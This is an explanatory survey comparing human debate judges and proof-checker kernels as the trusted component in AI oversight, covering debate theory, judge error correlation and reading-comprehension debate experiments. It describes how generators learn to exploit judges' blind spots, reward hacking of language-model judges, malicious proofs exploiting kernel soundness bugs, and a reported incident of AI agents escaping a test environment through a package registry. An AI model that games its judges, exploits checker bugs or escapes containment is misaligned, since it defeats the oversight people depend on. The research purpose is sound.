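# Human judges and mechanical proof checkers as the trusted component in AI oversight

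## The component that has to be trusted, and the ways it can fail

AI oversight means deciding which of an AI system's outputs people should accept and act on. For easy tasks, a person can read the output, such as an email drafted by a language model, and judge whether it is good enough. But the same person cannot judge forty thousand lines of code, or a proof in a branch of mathematics they never studied, just by reading it. Researchers have proposed two remedies. In one, AI systems argue with each other and a person decides which argued better. In the other, the AI system must attach a formal proof to its answer, and a small program checks the proof.

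Both remedies start from a generator, an AI system that produces answers, programs or proofs and that nobody has grounds to trust. Asking the generator whether its work is right doesn't help, because its reply is just as untrusted. Something else has to judge the work, and this is the trusted component, the part of the scheme whose mistakes nothing else in the scheme would catch. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) takes this arrangement from a branch of computer science that dates from the 1980s, in which a trustworthy verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a far more powerful prover that it cannot trust. Under reasonable assumptions, the verifier can settle many more problems this way than it could alone, with a limited chance of being misled.

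The trusted component can fail by accepting a wrong answer or an invalid proof (a false acceptance), or by rejecting a right answer or a valid proof (a false rejection). A component that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, but it is useless. Theorists therefore ask for two properties together, which *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) states informally. Completeness means that if the claim is true, some prover can convince the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with small probability.

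Soundness must hold against every prover, including the most deceptive, so a good record on ordinary answers is weak evidence of it. Suppose a trusted component errs on one ordinary answer in a thousand. A generator whose training rewards acceptance can learn which kinds of wrong answer the component accepts and produce more of them. The component's error rate on that generator's answers may then be far above one in a thousand.

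### A person who judges a debate

The first candidate is the judge in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI agents each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. OpenAI's web summary of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the agents to expert witnesses before a jury.

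The whole scheme rests on one claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical matter for each setting. If it holds, the judge gets a great deal for little reading. A full case for an answer may branch into thousands of points and counterpoints, but the agents follow only the branch they disagree about, down to something the judge can settle directly. (Later work has a good deal to say about how far this reaches in theory.)

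In the original proposal, the verdict is mainly a training signal. Once training is over, the system can answer without a debate or a judge. A consistent blind spot in the judge would therefore do more damage than a single bad verdict, because training would reward both agents for exploiting it.

Debate was hard to test in 2018 because the debaters should know more than the judge, and few AI systems then knew more than a person about anything one could argue over. Irving and colleagues suggested using debaters who know more than the judge in place of debaters who think better. Experimenters who follow this suggestion often let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot see, which is called information asymmetry. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, possibly a wrong one, and the judge may ask questions.

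The judge can be a model rather than a person. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most debates. In their own first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to name a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Today the judge is often a language model. That model is then the trusted component, and people influence its verdicts only through any human judgments used to train it.

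### A kernel that checks a proof

The second candidate, the mechanical proof checker, is part of a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematical statements and proofs as code. Lean and Rocq are two widely used proof assistants. The checker tests whether every step of a proof follows the rules of a fixed logic. The core that does this checking is called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with "the minimum amount of machinery required" to build expressions of the logic and check them.

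*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains how a proof reaches the kernel in Lean. Somebody writes a specification, the formal statement to be proved. The generator writes a proof in a fairly convenient language, with commands called tactics that search for steps automatically. Another part of Lean translates this into a tree of deductions in the bare language of the logic. The kernel checks each step in the tree against the rules, the axioms and the theorems it has already stored, then accepts or rejects the proof.

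Only that last stage has to be right. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so nobody needs to trust the automation or the AI system that ran it. The library of earlier theorems can also grow without limit, because every entry has its own checked proof and the kernel stays the same size. For further assurance, a separately written program, called an independent checker, can check the same formal proof again. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one for Lean that can verify all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50% slower than the original checker.

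In practice the trusted component is larger than the kernel. Bolan and colleagues answered some 22 million questions about which of 4,694 algebraic laws imply which others. Lean checked direct proofs of about 600,000 of the answers. Ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest from those, so the full result also depends on these programs being correct.

A submitted proof is also a program, and can do harm when it runs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest submissions, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which set out to trick the user or exploit bugs, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the theorem statement in a trusted environment. A tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms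 that it proves the statement the person wrote. Even then, the user has to trust the logic, the kernel's code, the tool, the sandbox and the person who wrote the statement.

Generators already work this way. According to *ProofStudio* (2026), Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to write proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries do not crash, under stated assumptions about execution and input size, and Rocq checked the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no human reviews any proof. Lean's kernel still cannot check parts of the project's hardware work, because no general translator from the hardware description language to Lean existed, so the project relies on other checking tools for those parts.

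### One sorting program, two verdicts

Suppose a generator submits a program with the claim that it correctly sorts every list of numbers. The program removes the first number, sorts the rest, and inserts the removed number where it belongs. Its one fault is that the insertion step drops the number if it meets an equal one, so given 2, 1, 2 the program returns 1, 2.

In a debate, the human judge reads the claim, the agents' arguments about it, and perhaps some of the code. Alice, the first agent, argues that the program is correct because inserting a number in its place keeps a sorted list sorted. Bob replies that the program loses repeated numbers and gives the list 2, 1, 2 as an example. Alice may say that Bob has misread the insertion step. The judge can settle this by tracing the program on those three numbers, which anyone patient can do on paper, and Bob wins. But if Bob misses the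 fault, the judge sees a fluent argument for the program and a weak objection to it, and very likely accepts the claim.

If the program had no fault, all of Bob's objections would fail and the person would rule the program correct. That verdict means that none of Bob's objections convinced this judge. It supports the claim about all lists only to the extent that Bob would have found a list the program gets wrong, if one existed.

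The kernel receives none of the conversation. It gets the program as a formal definition, a proof, and this specification:

∀ l : Ordered(sort(l)) ∧ Rearrangement(l, sort(l))

This means that for every list l, the output is in ascending order and contains exactly the entries of l, each as often as before. For a correct program, one can prove this by induction on the length of the list. The case of the empty list is immediate. For longer lists, the proof uses the lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list gives an ordered list with exactly that one extra entry. The lemma applies only to ordered lists, so the proof must also show that the output for the shorter list is ordered. If this step is missing, the kernel rejects the whole proof, however obvious the step may be to a reader.

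For the faulty program, the first half of the specification is true and provable, but the second half is false. If the logic is consistent, the second half has no valid proof, so a correctly written kernel will reject any attempted proof the generator submits, however long, without help from Bob.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the definitions and axioms. Here the statement covers infinitely many lists, which no debate transcript does. Acceptance doesn't establish how long the program takes or whether the machine runs it as the definition describes. If somebody had left out the second half of the specification, the kernel would have correctly followed its rules and accepted the program that loses numbers.

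Rejection means even less, only that the submitted proof does not establish the given statement. A correct program with a faulty proof is rejected just as the faulty program is. The kernel made no error in checking the proof, but someone who wanted a working sorting program would count this as a false rejection.

### Suspected weaknesses

Irving and colleagues raised doubts about human judges in the original proposal. One was belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They also worried that a capable enough system could talk a person into something dangerous, and hoped that short statements would make this harder and give the opponent time to point it out. Fatigue may also make judges unreliable, since a person who traces one run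 of a program carefully may be less careful by the fortieth. Rhetoric may also mislead them, because a judge who cannot follow the substance can still respond to tone and confidence, and a generator can easily produce both.

In one thought experiment by Irving and colleagues, the human judge does nearly the same job as a proof checker. Two agents debate a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One agent, Alice, says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The agents narrow the dispute to a single inference, which is full of words the judge does not know but simple enough in form that a person can in principle check it. The researchers left open whether people are good at this, and whether an agent could get a hidden flaw past both the opponent and the judge. They suggested majority votes, selection of better judges and training as possible remedies.

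Fatigue and eloquence do not affect a kernel, but its verdict covers little. An accepted proof establishes only the statement given, within the checker's logic, and only if the checker's code has no serious bug. Bolan and colleagues use "soundness bug" for a bug that lets false statements through, and describe such bugs as rare but not unknown. The standard way to demonstrate one is to get the checker to accept a proof of False, a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, a generator that found such a bug could prove anything, including that the faulty sorting program is correct.

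The other weakness is that the kernel does not understand what a specification is for. If a specification for sorting doesn't require the output to keep the input's entries, a person reading it may notice, but the kernel will not, so only human review can catch the omission. Many questions also can't be given to the kernel at all. Two agents can debate "Should we interview Eve?", an example from the original debate paper that comes with a job applicant's résumé, but nobody knows how to write that question as a specification.

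### Two proposals that rest on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would build the control of very capable AI on the proof checker. They want such systems to run only as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that running it meets a specification, on hardware that will not run anything else. Dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesis machines would check for compliance in the same way before each action. They propose this partly because they distrust human judges, expecting AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard such equipment. Checking a proof takes little computation, and they point to a checker for the Metamath system that takes 300 lines of Python. People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance, and "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker". They expect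 most deployed programs to be ordinary code that a proof can cover, carrying out algorithms discovered by neural networks. Their claim that this is the only path to controllable AI has drawn a good deal of criticism.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI system, but it depends on the world model. In a simple example from the paper, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a property proved relative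 to the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 37%.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give. They put evaluation by a pool of human judges at level 1 on the specification scale, which runs from 0 to 7, and a formal proof at level 9 of 10 on the verifier scale. With a formal proof, they say, people would need to understand only the few hundred lines of the verifier, not the system or the proof. They admit that a requirement such as "never give harmful advice" is very hard to formalise, and they want society to decide by collective deliberation how much risk the specification should allow. People would still make judgments under this scheme, but about the specification and the world model, before the system runs.

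## What the theory guarantees, and what it assumes about the judge

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need, has exact results on when a weak verifier can rely on a strong prover it does not trust. Suppose a prover multiplies two very large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the product is C. The verifier can check this with far less work than redoing the multiplication. It picks a random list r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the comparison fails with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover did. After twenty comparisons with fresh random lists, the chance of accepting a wrong product is below one in a million, and a correct product always passes.

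Interactive proofs add an exchange of questions and answers. In the usual definition, the verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 2/3 (completeness) and a false claim with probability at most 1/3 (soundness). Repeating the exchange can make both error probabilities arbitrarily small. In the best-known result, Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier running in polynomial time can check an answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means no more than a fixed power of the length of the input.

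*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that these methods need a mathematically exact description of the task. If the task is to draft a contract that a careful lawyer would approve, the only description is the lawyer's judgment. Theorists model such judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. Shamir's theorem doesn't hold for computations that can consult an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the intuition: if the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all and saves no work. A second prover who argues against the first solves this problem because he can tell the verifier which answers to check.

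### A judge who is right about the last step

In the theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H. Without any debate, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If Alice may offer one statement x in support of her answer to a question q, and Bob may reply with y, then Alice can win exactly when some x survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y : H(q, x, y) = 1

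Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play answers every question in PSPACE. Shamir's result covers the same class, but the debate result still holds when H consults an oracle.

One example is counting the primes below a large number, such as 2²⁰, which is a little over a million. Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after twenty splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number for primality.

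But suppose the judge makes one mistake in the whole range and judges the prime 1,000,003 to be composite. If Alice knows this, she can understate the total by one and place the whole discrepancy at that number. Bob correctly traces the discrepancy to 1,000,003, but the judge rules for Alice. She can win this debate every time, even though the judge is wrong about only one number in a million.

The theorem avoids the difficulty by letting us choose the judge H to suit the problem, but we can't choose a person's beliefs that way. In the informal version, the debate continues until it reaches a statement the human can judge correctly, meaning that the losing agent doesn't expect any further statement to change the human's mind. A debate would also end if the human held a false belief that the losing agent didn't expect to change. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies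 only.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits of a debate that a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. For a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, which comes to 23 bits for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates. The judge has to read those bits correctly, however. A judge with an independent 1% chance of misreading each bit would read all 23 correctly only 79% of the time.

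### Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might be able to win only by searching through every possible solution, which no real AI system can do. Doubly-efficient debate, described in a 2024 paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, limits how much computation the honest debater needs. Alice must present her reasoning as a transcript whose steps a person could check one by one. Bob disputes a step, and people judge only that step. If solving the problem takes T units of time, the honest debater needs about T log T, and the number of human judgments stays constant however large T is. The guarantee holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

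Human judgment is the oracle in these protocols. The debaters may simulate it privately to plan their arguments, but the verifier consults actual people. In the simplest version, a person always gives the same answer to the same question. In another version, the answers are random and each query gets an independent draw. The right answer is then whatever the full computation, including its noisy human judgments, would return more than two thirds of the time. Random disagreement between people therefore does no harm, but a prejudice that most people share becomes part of the definition of the right answer.

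An earlier version of the paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), leaves open whether debate can still verify a computation if the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions chosen by an adversary, or on a randomly chosen set. The main theorem for random judgments also has a formal proof in Lean. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from its definitions, but no proof checker can confirm that the oracle in those definitions accurately models a human.

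Producing the transcript takes the most work. For a large software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was attractive because it avoided this. Alice could divide a claim into subclaims, Bob could pick one, and the two could continue from there without writing out the rest.

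That recursive form has a serious weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 difficult subclaims, and neither she nor Bob can tell which of them is false. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong, but he has to pick a subclaim. If only one is false and he guesses, he finds it with probability 1/100, and Alice can then divide that one in the same way. After three levels his chance is one in a million. Otherwise the debate ends at a true statement, and Alice wins with a false claim even though the judge made no mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments emerged in Barnes's experiments without anyone planning them.

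In their remedy, Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice has hidden a flaw that she can't find herself, she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is unreasonable, and Bob wins. Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice.

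Under the protocol, honest provers lose some arguments they should win. If a true claim rests on 100 subclaims that must all hold, Bob can give each a probability of 99%. Each estimate is close to correct, but together they leave the conclusion in doubt. The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of the subclaims shift slightly. Without one, Alice loses even if she is right, so instability causes false rejections, not false acceptances. The soundness guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It relies on a Bob constructed in response to Alice's particular strategy, which is a weaker condition than having one Bob who works against every strategy Alice might use.

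The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because the definition of stability used conditional probabilities of subclaims instead of marginal ones. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the present authors, found and fixed the error. In forum comments, Irving gives another condition, which is that both debaters need the same heuristics. In practice, they should be the same model or similar ones, because a stronger or very different Alice could find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

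Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, keep the stability requirement and drop most of the other restrictions. In their protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to pursue. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers do. If the assumption is not justified, at most half do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random among the two thirds she listed and hits a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If she had listed 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules let him object that such an argument is too sensitive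 instead.

The general measure, ρ, is the fractional block sensitivity of the argument. Bob has a strategy that catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and ρ is 4 in the example with two thirds. Over three levels, his chance of catching a lie is therefore at least 1/64 per debate, so about 293 independent debates bring Alice's chance of escaping detection below 1%. Checking the whole tree, with 99 papers at each branching, would take almost a million judgments. Honesty is the best strategy for each player whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do essentially better.

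Human judgment again enters only at the last step, and the proof assumes it is right. If the judge rejected a true final statement 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have only about a 5% chance of surviving all 293 debates. Asking several people about each final statement would help if their mistakes were independent.

The sensitivity measure also shows which arguments are poorly suited to debate. If a conclusion needs every one of 1,000 steps, as in an ordinary mathematical proof, ρ is 1,000. Debate under these rules is therefore a poor way to check a long proof, unless Alice finds a way to make the same case that depends less on each step. A kernel avoids this problem because it checks every step.

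### One prover and a fallible reviewer

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AI models that are properly motivated to argue, at least one of which must be honest. Li and colleagues' protocol partly addresses the honesty requirement by making honesty the winning strategy, though training still has to find that strategy. The protocol still assumes that the models are equally able. Chen and colleagues therefore return to a single prover and ask which computations a verifier can check without an opponent's help.

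Such a protocol exists for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change, but no such protocol can exist for every computation that consults an oracle. If ε is 1%, a prover must falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the output, so the probability that 300 random checks all miss the falsified answers is below 5%. Later questions to the oracle may depend on earlier answers, which the prover could revise without being noticed, so the real protocols also require the prover to first send a checksum, a short summary that commits it to all the answers. Some versions are secure against any cheating prover, others only against one that runs in polynomial time.

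Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural condition when people are the oracle, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing the question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps with occasional slips, but not with a mistake that most people make however the question is phrased. They also give a protocol that needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. A database can take that form, but there is no particular reason to think human judgment does.

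In all these protocols, a person answers an occasional question and the answer counts as true. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make the person the verifier, who can get the checks wrong. A reviewer puts a series of checks to a language model that defends a claim. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest probability with which the reviewer executes it correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes a check with probability at most

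1 − c(1 − q)

If q is 0.20 and c is 0.985, this is about 0.21, and a false claim has about a 4.5% chance of passing two such checks. The reviewer rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once the product of these bounds falls to a target δ chosen beforehand. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most δ, however the model adapts its replies. A true claim has to pass every round, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is the product, over all rounds, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the reviewer checks correctly. In one example, where reliability drops slightly from round to round, the limits are 10% for false acceptance and 20% for false rejection. Reviews of 2 to 11 checks meet both limits, but a twelfth check makes false rejection too likely.

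Zhang and colleagues also compare one large check with several small ones, again using matrix multiplication. Redoing the whole multiplication is an exact check, but under their assumptions a person does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the false acceptance rate may reach 6.2%. Five random comparisons that take the same total effort lower the bound to 3.3%, and a true claim passes all five at least 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on guesses about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet the same targets.

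Small checks also work only if a false claim is wrong in enough places. The running example is a conference schedule with J requirements, such as two sessions with the same speaker not overlapping. If only one requirement fails, a random check finds it with probability 1/J. With 200 requirements, it takes about 600 random checks to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%, so checking all 200 in turn would be quicker.

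The theorem's demanding assumption is that c holds after every possible dialogue and for every reply the model might give. The rounds do not need to be independent. If some reply reliably makes the reviewer misread the evidence, the true c for that reply is zero, and passing the check shows nothing. Zhang and colleagues leave c to be established for each application, and their simulations had no human participants.

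### Independent errors and shared errors

The theorems above handle random mistakes, either by repeating the check or by including the mistakes in the model. They help much less with mistakes that judges share. If a false claim passes each of five independent checks with probability 0.3, it passes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. But if all the judges accept 10% of false claims because they share the same mistaken belief, and err independently on the rest, the false acceptance rate never falls below 10%, however many judges check each claim.

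| Checks a claim must pass | False acceptance, independent errors | False acceptance, shared mistake on 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

These figures assume that false claims arrive at random. If a generator learns to exploit the shared mistake, the 10% could rise towards 100%. Requiring five passes also means rejecting some true claims. If each judge independently passes a true claim with probability 0.95, all five pass it only 77% of the time.

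Majority votes have the same limit. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of the share of wrong votes among K judges as

(1/K) · ε(1 − ε) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

where ε is each judge's error rate and ρ now stands for the correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is zero, five judges have a fifth of the variance of one. If ρ is 0.8, they still have 84% of it, and a thousand judges have 80%. The best jury of three in the study was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. Strong models make most of their mistakes on the same items.

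*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) directly tests the independence assumption. On two collections of judging tasks, LLMBar and PandaLM, a forecast of jury accuracy that assumed independent votes was typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while one that used the measured correlation was off by less than one point. These results concern language models. Human judges may well be more varied, though people who share a profession or a textbook also share errors.

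Training against a judge makes its shared errors worse than any fixed percentage suggests. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning in which a language model supplies the reward. In a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a model trained this way learns to fool the judge into giving high rewards, and that adding a debate opponent reduces this. But according to the paper, hacking of the judge is still the expected default outcome of debate training with current models and protocols, unless the rules restrict the players. It seems much harder for a debater to learn to convince a judge of the true solution than to exploit the judge's blind spots. The theorems don't rule this out, because they all assume either that the judge's answers are correct or that its errors stay within a fixed limit.

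Irving regards debate as a fast way to evaluate an enormous computation made of human judgments, which nobody could carry out in full. Its safety then depends on whether the full computation would give a safe answer even with small disturbances, and on whether debate training arrives at that answer. Systematic human bias can distort the full computation itself, and then even a perfect protocol returns the biased result. Irving thinks some protocols may be robust to some kinds of systematic error, but calls this a big issue that needs more work.

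### What a proof checker can decide

A proof checker needs no opponent and no estimate of its reliability on each step, because checking a given proof is decidable, meaning that a program can always settle it in finitely many steps. A formal proof is a finite list of deductions, and the checker's kernel tests them one by one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, note that the proof's length and content limit in advance the number of steps the check can take.

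Deciding whether a statement has a proof at all is a different problem. "This statement has a proof" is an existence claim, which logicians write Σ₁, and a single proof establishes it. "This program has no exploit", where an exploit is an input that makes the program do something forbidden, is a universal claim, written Π₁. One exploit refutes it, but a finite list of harmless inputs establishes it only if the list includes every possible input.

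Kang and Kim apply this to two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. In both cases, they argue, a statistical system proposed candidates and a mechanical test showed which ones worked. The mathematicians wanted to establish existence claims, and each accepted proof settled one. The people running the test environment wanted to establish a universal claim, that there was no way out, but they had only tests that had found none.

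A better generator doesn't remove the limit. Kang and Kim consider any program that proposes candidate proofs, checks each one, and gives up after a budget that it computes beforehand. Its "yes" is always right if the checker is right, but its "no" is wrong for infinitely many provable statements. If it were wrong for only finitely many, someone could list them in a table, and the program and table together would correctly decide for every statement whether it has a proof. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So when a generator fails to find a proof that the sorting program works, the sorting program may be faulty, the proof may be too hard to find, or the sorting program may be correct but have no proof in that logic.

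A debate verdict in Alice's favour also rests on Bob's failed search for a convincing objection. The debate theorems are useful because they show how good Bob's search is. If Alice's claim about the published papers is false, a random pick exposes her with probability at least 1/4, so repeated failure to expose her is real evidence in her favour. There is no such figure for the claim that no exploit exists. A single bad input among 2⁶⁴ would make that claim false, and a billion random tests would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding it.

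Kang and Kim's definition of assurance is too strict to show this difference. Under it, a claim is assured only if it has a derivation, so a thousand passed tests never assure a universal claim, however much evidence they provide. Their contrast between mathematics and security is also less sharp than the title suggests. One of the October results states that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region, which, like "no exploit", is a claim that something doesn't exist. Mathematicians can rely on that result if its proof is good, but a list of places where no zero turned up would not be enough. The defenders had no proof in July, though no theorem about undecidability prevented them from having one. Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety, as Kang and Kim say themselves.

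A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs of a program by using an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the forbidden behaviour. Each of these conditions concerns a single state or a single step, but together they cover runs of any length. Once someone has found such a proof, a kernel can check it like any other, and the claim about all runs is then as trustworthy as the checker and the logic.

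The kernel must accept only valid derivations, which is itself a universal claim about a program. Lean's developers fixed several bugs in 2026 that had let its kernel accept invalid ones. The logic must also be consistent. Suppose a logic strong enough for basic arithmetic proved a program safe although an exploit existed. Running the exploit is a finite computation, so the logic could also prove that the exploit works, and it would then be inconsistent. A consistent logic therefore proves a safety claim of this kind only if the claim is true. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic of this strength can prove its own consistency. The user has to take it on trust, though every proof in that logic shares this one assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century.

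The remaining conditions are that the definitions express what people mean by "safe" and that the mathematical model matches the machine that actually runs. Kang and Kim attribute the July failure to a mismatch between model and machine. The testers treated the environment's package registry as a channel for fetching software, but agents could also make the registry send requests to other servers. Even a valid proof that nothing could escape the environment as modelled would not have stopped the agents from getting out.

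## Debate experiments on reading comprehension

Only experiments can show whether people and language models judge as well as the debate theorems assume. The best-known experiments, from 2022 to 2024, use short stories that the debaters can read but the judge can at most skim. The first two found that debate did not help human judges, but the next two found that it did.

### The story as hidden knowledge

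All four experiments take their questions from a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *QuALITY* (2021). The dataset has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), most of them old science fiction stories. Hired writers read a whole text and wrote ten questions about it, each with four possible answers. Five people then tried each question with only 40 seconds to skim or search the text. Three to five others answered it after reading the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong but the careful readers agreed on an answer. About half the questions were hard by this definition. When three new readers with unlimited time voted on each hard question, the majority matched the official answer 89.1% of the time.

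For each debate, the experimenters keep the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and assign a debater to each. The debaters know more than the judge, and the experimenters can score the verdict because they know which answer is correct. The stories are fiction, so the judge can't work out the answer from general knowledge.

Withholding the text from the judge imitates a person supervising an AI system that has read ten thousand papers. The person can't read them all and has to rely on what the system points out. But the debaters in these experiments know more than the judge without reasoning better, and the judge could catch up by reading for half an hour.

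The questions also vary in how much reading they need. In the careful readers' ratings of hard questions, a sentence or two of context was enough about 19% of the time, and at least a third of the text was needed 26% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a later benchmark that reused 202 of the questions, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs. Most disputes therefore depend on a passage that somebody can point to.

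### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers. Each wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for an assigned answer and backed them with one to three snippets from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong.

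The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 for each correct answer. They could see the whole story for only 90 seconds. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the story, the snippets, and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took judges to its place in the text.

Judges were more accurate when they saw snippets, but adding arguments didn't improve their accuracy further. On the roughly half of questions where both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they ignored the arguments, some from the start and others after finding them too misleading.

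Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never answered each other. Much the same team therefore added a round of rebuttals, as Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues report in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). This time they tried out 32 freelance judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges could also abstain. Under the first pay scheme it was worth abstaining if they were less than 60% sure, and under the second if they were less than 75% sure. These were their verdicts after the second round:

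| Worth abstaining below | Judge sees the story and | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

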